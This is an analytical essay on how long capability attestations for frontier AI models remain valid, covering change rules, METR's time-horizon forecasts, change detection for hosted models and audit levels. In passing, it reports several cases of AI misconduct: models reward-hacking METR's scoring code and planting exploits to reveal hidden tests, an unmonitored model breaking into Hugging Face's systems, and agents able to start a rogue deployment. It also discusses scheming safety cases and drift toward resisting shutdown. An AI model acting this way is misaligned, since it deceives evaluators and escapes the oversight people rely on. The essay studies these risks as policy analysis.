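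That arrangement gives developers a reason to be vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that promised to re-test after a "meaningful" gain has much more room to argue that it kept its promise than one that promised to re-test after a five-point gain.

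| Rule | What makes a change material | Who judges first | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | "Meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the justification | Google | A new critical capability assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "Significantly more capable" than all models already analyzed | Anthropic | A published risk analysis |
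| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | OpenAI | Automated capability tests and a report |
| EU Code of Practice | Something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the risks | The developer | An updated report to the AI Office |
| EU guidelines for modifiers | More than one third of the original training compute | The modifier | The modifier takes on a provider's duties |
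| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | The provider | A new conformity assessment |
| California's SB 53 | "Substantially modified", by the developer's own criteria | The developer | A new transparency report |

The rules differ more in what they require after a material change than in how they word the condition. After what each rule would call a material change, Google must carry out a new assessment, Anthropic must produce an analysis, and a Californian developer must make a disclosure. Someone relying on an attestation needs to know which of these to expect, because a disclosure that the model has changed does not show that it is still below the threshold.

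### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates more precisely. It has long applied a material-change rule to medical devices. For many devices, the maker needs a new clearance for a modification that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Machine learning made this rule harder to work under, because makers of AI software want to retrain it regularly. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which let a maker carry out specified future changes without a new application each time.

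The FDA's guidance for AI software asks for three things in a plan:

- a description of the modifications, specific enough for the FDA to review each one;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that the new version must pass and the way the maker will release it;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

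The maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new models of scanner. The plan would name the test images and the lowest acceptable rate of detection. The maker can release the retrained software under the plan only if it passes, and then records the result. The software also has to keep its intended use, so the maker could not use the plan to start diagnosing tumors. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

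An evaluator could attach such a plan to a capability attestation. For the laboratory model, the plan might let the developer retrain refusals every month on data containing no biology. After each update, the developer would repeat the original questions with refusals switched off. The attestation would carry over if the score stayed within two percentage points of the original 52 percent. Otherwise, the evaluator would suspend it. A developer could then train a model to resist a new jailbreak without automatically losing the attestation.

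The tolerance would need to take sampling error into account. With 500 questions, a score of 52 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the score could easily move by two points even if the skill had not changed. To detect a change that small, the developer would have to use more questions or compare the answers one by one.

Plans of this kind suit routine maintenance better than improvement. The stroke software does one job, and its maker can measure how well it does it. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and an update meant to improve one skill may improve another that nobody listed. A plan also covers only what the developer controls, so it can't be used to approve in advance a scaffold that a user will write next year. The FDA also has legal powers over a company that departs from its plan, while an evaluator may have only a contract and the threat of withdrawing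 its signature.

### Can developers judge their own changes?

Except for the modifier's compute threshold and FDA-approved plans, these rules let the developer judge first whether a change is material. Supporters of the strict rule object to this because the developer has a motive to call a change minor. The December 2025 review by Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI measured how firmly companies had committed themselves. It scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent on a criterion meant that the company did not mention the practice, and 100 percent meant an exemplary commitment.

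Two of the criteria bear directly on updates.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| How often the company evaluates its models | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven of the twelve at 10% or below |
| How evaluations allow for gains after initial training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven of the twelve at 10% or below |

Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

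The review gave Anthropic a perfect score on frequency because version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, combined fixed time intervals with steps in compute. Anthropic has since dropped the compute steps, so the review's best example of a clear trigger is no longer in force. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent for promising to evaluate every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

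These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a vague framework may test every update thoroughly, and that one with a precise framework may ignore it. They also marked down discretionary phrases such as "may consider", so a policy built on judgement was bound to score badly. That is still a reasonable way to score for relying parties, who can't watch the company decide that an update is immaterial and may never learn that it considered the question.

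A case from 2026 gives a more direct reason for doubt. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The decision not to monitor it did not involve an attestation, but it was the same sort of decision as a finding that an update is immaterial. In both, the developer estimates a model's abilities and uses the estimate to decide that a precaution is unnecessary.

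OpenAI responded with a fixed rule that now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its model Sol. This adds roughly 20 percent in computation. Someone must still judge how a model compares with Sol, but the decision to monitor no longer depends on a guess about what that model might do.

A defender of the material-change view could accept all this and propose that an AI evaluator, rather than the developer, decide which changes are major, as the certification authority does for security products. The developer would send the evaluator a record of every update, including those it considered trivial, with the results of a few quick tests. The evaluator would then decide whether the attestation carried over and publish its decision. This would take much less work than a full re-test after each update, but its reliability would be limited by how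 well the quick tests detected real gains in capability.

Some changes would still be missed because nobody at the company makes them. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or below on monitoring risks outside their own models, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. A developer that reviews only its own updates can truthfully report that it has changed nothing while its model becomes more dangerous in other people's hands. The EU Code handles this better than Google's two-part test, because its test concerns what has happened to the justification and does not require a new version of the model.

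The size of a change alone doesn't show whether it is material. If the threshold is 60 percent, a gain of three points makes no difference to a laboratory claim that the model is below the threshold when the model scored 20 percent, but it makes the claim false when the model scored 58. If an attestation gives only the verdict "below threshold", the people who rely on it can't tell whether a change is material, even if they know that the model gained exactly three points.

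## The view that an attestation should carry a safety margin and an end date

An attestation that ends when the system changes stays in force until someone notices the change, and some gains in ability go unnoticed. A user may keep a better scaffold private, the developer may already be running a stronger model inside the company, and nobody can list next year's prompting methods. Supporters of safety margins and end dates therefore want an evaluator to sign only if the measured ability is well below the threshold, and to state a date after which nobody should rely on the result without a new test.

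The safety margin is the gap an evaluator leaves between a model's measured ability and the threshold to allow for later gains. The attestation also needs an end date, because those gains will eventually use up the margin. An end date alone is not enough, because a model just below the threshold could cross it a week after the evaluator signs.

The main advantage of an end date is that relying parties can apply it without knowing whether the model has changed. The drawback is that some attestations will expire although nothing relevant has changed, and others will stay in force for months after a jump in ability.

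### METR's six-month forecast

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, issued an assessment of this kind on November 19, 2025, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR asked whether this model, or any that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could acquire and keep the resources it needed to run independently of people. METR calls the second ability rogue replication. The assessment did not cover misuse, persuasion, or chemical and biological weapons.

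METR measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. It gave the model a set of software tasks, estimated how long each would take a skilled person, and fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The time horizon at a 50 percent success rate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. At an 80 percent success rate, it was only about half an hour.

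METR then checked whether the model was an incremental step from GPT-5, which had a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The new result fell between the predictions of two trends that METR had fitted earlier, one doubling every seven months and the other every four. Other benchmarks and METR's own impressions also pointed to a mild improvement. In its report on GPT-5, METR had cleared "further incremental development", meaning gains no larger than the gain from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in architecture or in what the model could access. This clearance was partly circular, because it applied to future models only if they didn't improve much. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR limited the clearance to a set period instead of a set amount of improvement.

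The projection had three steps:

1. METR resampled its data many times, a technique called bootstrapping. Each time, it re-estimated both the past growth rate of OpenAI's models and the time horizon of the new one.
2. In each resample, it extended the growth forward from the new model, but as if the model had existed 60 days earlier. OpenAI might have had something equally capable in internal use before the release.
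3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected time horizons.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To get there from the central estimate, time horizons would have had to double about every three months. METR judged that most reasonable extrapolations of the trend would stay below 20 hours, and adopted that as its upper bound. It added that confidential information from OpenAI, which readers can't check, supported the bound.

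METR argued that a 20-hour time horizon was below the dangerous level, but it did not specify that level. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy settings than on benchmarks. For example, agents that solved hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. To speed up research tenfold, AI would also have to do almost all the engineering with little oversight, since just reviewing and correcting its code can take people more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it.

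METR could not rule out a break in the trend behind its forecast, for example because of an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. It also assumed, without verifying, that several statements by OpenAI were true, including that OpenAI had not suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

This is a better model for attestations than a bare verdict because it gives a measured value, a bound, a period, and a list of assumptions whose failure would undermine it. Its weakness is that the exceptions are events inside OpenAI. METR hoped to set up ways of catching trend breaks early, but the report described no arrangement under which OpenAI would announce one, so a relying party could not tell whether an exception had ended the six-month period early.

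### Working out a validity period

A simple formula gives the period directly. Let h be the measured time horizon, d the time in which time horizons double, and T the threshold. After t months the projected time horizon is h × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives the longest period for which the attestation can run:

> t = d × log₂(T/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the measurement and the threshold, and d is the time each one takes. With METR's 20-hour bound as T, the central estimate of 2.7 hours leaves 2.9 doublings, while the upper end of the interval, 5.83 hours, leaves 1.8.

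| Doubling time | Validity if h = 2.7 hours | Validity if h = 5.83 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 20.2 months | 12.4 months |
| 4 months | 11.6 months | 7.1 months |
| 3.6 months | 10.4 months | 6.4 months |

METR's six months fit within all these periods, but only just within the last. If the evaluator also subtracts two months for a head start inside the company, the two shortest periods fall to 5.1 and 4.4 months, so six months is too long for either. METR's own method is more lenient because it takes the 97.5th percentile of the combined projection, whereas the bottom right-hand figure pairs a fast trend with the top of the interval for h, and both are unlikely to be right at once. The better approach depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and for an attestation about weapons, the stricter pairing seems right.

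The attestation period shortens by one doubling time if h turns out to be twice as high, and by half if d turns out to be half as long.

The doubling time and the time horizon are both uncertain, the time horizon more so. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which corresponds to 4.3 months of validity at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

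The doubling time is less stable when the analyst changes the starting year. METR (2026) calculated 196 days for the whole trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With 89 days, the validity periods in the table would be 8.4 and 5.2 months. An evaluator who may choose the starting year can therefore more than double an attestation's validity period without changing the test result, so the attestation should state which year was used.

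A constant doubling time is an assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A doubling time estimated partly from the years when models were making the easier gain could be too short for the harder one. The end date would then be too early, which is the safer mistake for a claim that a model is below a threshold.

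METR estimated d by comparing successive models, so d includes the effect of new training. The formula therefore suits a forecast of what OpenAI might build, or a product that the developer keeps replacing under the same name. A frozen model can gain ability only through better elicitation, so the date the formula gives for it will usually be too early.

The formula also does not carry over directly to tests with a percentage score, because scores cannot keep doubling when the maximum is 100 percent. For the laboratory test, an evaluator would need a record of how fast models' scores on such questions have been rising. If they had risen by two points a month, the eight-point margin between 52 and 60 would last four months. Few dangerous capability tests have a public record as long as the one for software tasks, so in biology or chemistry the end date will depend more on judgement than on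 a fitted trend.

### How the forecast turned out

The best public test of the forecast is GPT-5.4, which METR added to its results on April 10, 2026. According to Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, the model's 50 percent time horizon was about 5.7 hours under METR's standard scoring, less than half the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. The standard scoring counts a run as a failure if the model reward-hacked, or exploited the test's scoring code instead of doing the task. If those runs count as successes, the time horizon is about 13 hours, less than half an hour below the worst case.

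The 20-hour bound held with both ways of counting, but the second result is uncomfortably close to the projection. The choice between them mattered much less in November 2025, when it moved GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

The comparison is inexact because METR had changed its test in the meantime. In January it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate for the same model, GPT-5, rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. If the November projection had risen in the same proportion, its worst case would have been almost 21 hours, above METR's own upper bound. METR (2026) then corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. So an attestation with a numerical threshold has to name the versions of both the test and the model, or a revision of the test can end or extend it.

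GPT-5.4 was not OpenAI's latest model, either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes these measurements, lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a result. The forecast also covered models that OpenAI had developed but not released, which have no public time horizons. It is therefore known only that no published measurement of an OpenAI model exceeded the bound within the six months.

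Soon after they ended, in June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The measurement became unreliable, as METR got three very different results depending on how it treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
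|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

With the first result and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a new attestation with a 20-hour threshold could have stayed valid for about three months. With either of the other results, an evaluator could not have signed it. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

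That conclusion may well have been right. But in November 2025 METR used the trend to project forward from a measurement, whereas seven months later it used the trend to help decide what the present model could do. An attestation renewed on that basis would be weaker than the one it replaced, because the new test needs to detect whether a model has broken the trend.

Part of the problem was that the 20-hour bound was outside the range METR could measure well, so a re-test could not reliably show whether a model had crossed it. In November 2025, METR estimated that its tasks could measure time horizons of at least about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes with seven faulty tasks excluded, and warned that the method behind these figures was biased upwards. On its results page, METR now describes measurements above 16 hours with those tasks as unreliable. An evaluator should set T at a level the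 test can detect, even if the dangerous level is higher.

By November 2026, METR had harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The formula would have given almost the same number. Starting from 2.7 hours in November 2025, twelve months of growth gives 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, 22 hours with four months and 9 hours with seven. The match is partly luck, since the tasks had changed and the best public model in late 2026 was not necessarily OpenAI's. But an evaluator who had trusted the seven-month trend and signed for the full 20 months would have had eight months left on the attestation when public models were already past the threshold.

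METR's exceptions, breakthroughs and large increases in computing power, are single events that a company could report. They don't cover a gradual speed-up as AI takes over more of the research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. If time horizons grew faster in the same proportion, a validity period based on the older rate would be about twice as long as it should be, even with no event to report. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

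The extrapolation has also been criticised for overstating real-world ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with company data on real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as the time horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. This is a serious objection to using the trend to predict when AI will automate research, but a weaker one to using it to set an end date for a below-threshold claim. METR had already treated its benchmark as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, and if the benchmark overstates ability, the attestation expires early. That means extra testing, and perhaps a less useful product in the meantime.

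### Alert thresholds

The formula can also run the other way. An evaluator who already knows when the next test is due can work out how high a score is acceptable today. If the next test is i months away, the highest acceptable time horizon is:

> A = T / 2^(i/d)

With a 20-hour threshold and a test every six months, A is 11 hours if time horizons double every seven months, and 6.3 hours if they double every 3.6 months. A model above A may still be below the threshold, but it is too close to leave alone until the next test.

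Google DeepMind uses levels of this kind, called alert thresholds. It places one below each of its critical capability levels, the levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. If a model does not reach an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of testing will not reach the corresponding critical level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a paper from April 2026, describes this rule based on the company's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

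This is better than a date alone, because a model that improves faster than expected can set off the alert early, provided someone tests it. But the gap between the two levels depends on the same assumption about the pace of progress. An evaluator who expects a doubling every seven months might set the alert at 11 hours. If doubling actually takes 3.6 months, a model just below the alert would reach 20 hours in about three months, halfway to the next test. Whoever sets the alert threshold needs to lower it when progress speeds up, even if the tested model hasn't changed.

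*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is mainly about a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

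Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They wanted any such case to say how long it holds and why. Their more basic worry about this one was that the developer will be working to add the abilities whose absence the argument depends on, because situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth make an AI product more useful. They concluded that the case should state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

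The same worry applies to many capability attestations. Few developers try to make a model better at growing pathogens, but all of them want better programming, longer memory and more reliable planning. When a dangerous skill is close to one that customers pay for, normal product development can be expected to improve both, so an evaluator should allow a larger margin than the past average suggests.

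The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. If an AI system with access to the same controls could do as much damage without hiding anything, DeepMind's threshold was too high and the safety case was wrong from the first day, which no expiry date can fix.

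The duration was also hard to judge because the reviewers could not tell from the argument whether the "AI model" included scaffolds, tools and long-term memory, or how much of Google "internal deployment" covered. A margin that is large enough for a bare model in one research team may be too small for the same model with tools across the whole company.

### Reports by the calendar

Some rules set an interval. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, and each has a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every model Anthropic had publicly deployed by that date and some of its internal ones. It may mention later developments, but Anthropic does not guarantee that it covers them completely. If Anthropic determines that the risks from misalignment or automated research posed by certain internally used models significantly exceed those it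 has already analyzed, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of that determination, without waiting for the next report.

Attestations could copy the coverage date. Readers tend to count a document's age from its publication, but its evidence is older. If Anthropic publishes a report 30 days after its coverage date and the next one a full six months later, the information in the first will be seven months old just before the second appears. An evaluator should count the validity period from the end of testing rather than from the signature. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, and drafting and company review take additional time.

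The EU's Code of Practice sets a similar pace, requiring signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Act allows much longer for some high-risk systems, which receive a certificate from an independent assessor called a notified body. The certificate can last up to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and up to four years for uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification. The assessor can renew it after a re-assessment, and must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem in time.

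If someone used the formula to support a claim that a leading general-purpose model is below a threshold, it would give the amount of growth to allow for in each interval.

| Interval | Growth if time horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shortest cycle, including the 30 days (4 months) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| EU Code of Practice (6 months) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
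| Anthropic's longest cycle, including the 30 days (7 months) | 2 times | 3.8 times |
| AI Act certificate for a listed use (4 years) | 116 times | About 10,000 times |

The last row should not be read as a forecast, because its certificates are for systems with a defined purpose. A face-recognition system does not get better at programming when the newest language models do. A multi-year certificate can make sense for such a system, since the assessor is checking a stable product and can step in if it changes. The same term would be meaningless on a statement that a frontier model cannot do something dangerous, because no plausible margin could cover a period that long.

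The margins for the shorter intervals are demanding but possible to meet. To stay under a 20-hour threshold at the faster rate, a developer on a seven-month cycle would need a model with a measured time horizon below 5.2 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have passed on its central estimate of 2.7 hours but failed on the upper end of the estimate's range.

An end date also doesn't make anyone test again. METR's six months ran out on May 19, 2026. At the start of that month, the latest entry in METR's *Evaluation reports*, its list of assessments of particular models, was still the one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On the day of expiry, METR instead published a Frontier Risk Report on the internal models of OpenAI and three other companies. METR explained in its *Progress Report* (2026) that, for risks from misalignment, repeating company-wide assessments like this looked much more promising than assessing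 a single model at its release.

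## The view that ongoing assessment should replace dated statements

METR's move to repeated company-wide assessments fits a broader view that evaluators should keep monitoring a developer instead of issuing a one-time statement. A re-test trigger works only if someone outside the company learns that the triggering event has happened. But a developer can change a hosted model between one request and the next, and customers see only its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

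### How often hosted models change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely cited study of the problem, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 50 to 76 percent, so a claim that it scored below 60 would have been true in March but false in June. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, but this was a poor measure of its ability, because the June version mostly did not follow the instruction to reason step by step and called nearly every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so calling them all composite would score about 50 percent.

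OpenAI had labeled both versions by date, so the study is evidence that successive versions differ, not that anyone changed a model secretly. OpenAI also offers names that always point to its current version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, gpt-5-chat-latest, in conversations with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion or conspiratorial thinking. It compared the results from early October 2025 with those of an existing benchmark from mid-August. In August, harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, was about ten times as common as helpful behavior, such as suggesting outside help. By October the ratio had reversed. There were only 14 conversations, and different teams ran the two rounds. But an older model scored about the same both times, so the difference is less likely to have come from the testing.

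*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for detecting changes to a hosted model from outside. The test compares the model's answers with those from a trusted reference, such as published weights or the same service at an earlier date, and checks whether answers from different sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent and about ten answers per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77 percent for alterations such as compressing or watermarking the model. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. One or two false alarms would be normal in 31 tests, so most of these differences were probably real.

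A cheaper method uses log probabilities, which measure how likely a model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve models to customers' software. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at a steady rate, an endpoint would have about a one in three chance of at least one within six months. When the researchers wrote to some of the providers, Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

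Only 23 percent of the endpoints that researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without them, using prompts for which two first words are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then consistently gives one of the words.

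The chance of a false alarm is easy to calculate. If the two words are equally likely, n new answers will all begin with the same word with probability

> 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

which is one in four for three answers and one in 512 for ten. The researchers took only three answers a day, but they used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Accuracy in controlled tests | Results on commercial services |
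|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole answers | Text and a reference sample | 77% median detection with 5% false alarms | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
| Tracking log probabilities | Log probabilities | AUC 0.915 | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Near-tied prompts | Text only | AUC 0.90 | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |

AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who tests often needs a much stricter alarm threshold than these figures suggest, because an hourly test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year. In the log probability study, a jump raised an alarm only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and also met a minimum size.

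In one of the eight changes found with near-tied prompts, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a newer model with twice as many parameters. The company announced the switch in its public change log, but a customer who didn't read the log could have kept relying on an attestation for the smaller model.

Most alarms are harder to interpret. New server hardware can set off a test as easily as new training can, and a compressed model is usually no more capable than the original. A dishonest provider could also evade detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that recognizes the test prompts and answers them with the original model. A provider could also send only a fraction of requests to a substitute. To detect this, *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that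 the advertised model would be unlikely to give, and treats differences across all the answers as a sign of legitimate settings.

After an alarm, someone still has to measure what changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how easily that measurement can miss a change. Kaplan trained two small models on mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice, with the harmful part ranging from 0 to 100 percent, and then asked them about matters such as accepting shutdown. When one of the models reasoned before answering, it behaved the same after training on three-quarters harmful advice as after training on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An evaluator who re-tested the model only in its default configuration would have missed this shift. Because the shift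 was in behavior, it matters more to safeguard claims than to capability claims.

### What dated versions and change logs leave out

Developers give some notice of model changes. *Version Drift*, an essay on model versions, explains that OpenAI offers dated snapshots, Anthropic distinguishes fixed model identifiers from older aliases, and Google moves its "latest" names to each new release. A customer who uses a fixed identifier gets a more stable model. The log probability study partly supports this, because it detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and each hosting company runs in its own way.

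A dated name identifies the weights, or M in the below-threshold claim, but gives little information about C, which includes the system prompt, filters, tools and reasoning settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to C in its programming tool in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 and reversed the decision on April 7. An evaluator who tested the product at its default setting in March would have measured less ability than users got by default after the reversal, although the underlying model kept its name. Anthropic had explained the reduction inside the product. Software that called the model directly was unaffected, so an outside monitor of that service would not have detected the change.

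Another of the changes was a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. It got past human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A contract that requires notice of changes would not have given advance warning of this bug, because a developer can give notice only of changes it knows it has made. The providers in *Auditing a Moving Target* also did not always keep to the notice periods they had announced.

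A change log also covers only products on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a company may run many other versions, such as internal research models, previews for partners and models trained for one customer. An audit of the flagship product can be correct and still miss the company's riskiest system.

### From a few weeks of testing to continuous verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the highest level, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them. The readiness dates below are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and the later ones depend on investment.

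| Level | Duration and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; access to several versions of a system and some private information | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, sample logs, staff interviews and limited monitoring | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
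| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and automated monitoring for changes | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 is a weak basis for claiming that a system is below a capability threshold, because such a claim has to rule out abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals. At AAL-2, auditors also verify that the system they examine is the one the company has deployed.

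The paper proposes checking faster-changing things more often so that findings stay current. Auditors would review a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor hosted models' behavior continuously. Automatic downgrading of certificates after a material change is part of AAL-3, which was about a year away even on the paper's optimistic timetable. The paper also acknowledges that there is no agreement on how large a capability gain should trigger re-certification. With continuous access, auditors would learn of a change sooner, but someone would still have to decide whether it was material.

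### METR's assessment of four companies

METR (2025) had planned since November 2025 to assess each company as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the first result and covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could publish.

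In the assessment, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

This design avoids some of the problems with attesting a single release. The companies could not exclude a stronger internal model simply because they had not released it, and METR could test again without waiting for a launch. But the findings were still dated, and METR published them on May 19, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. If time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, they would have grown by half in that time. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust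 in the coming months.

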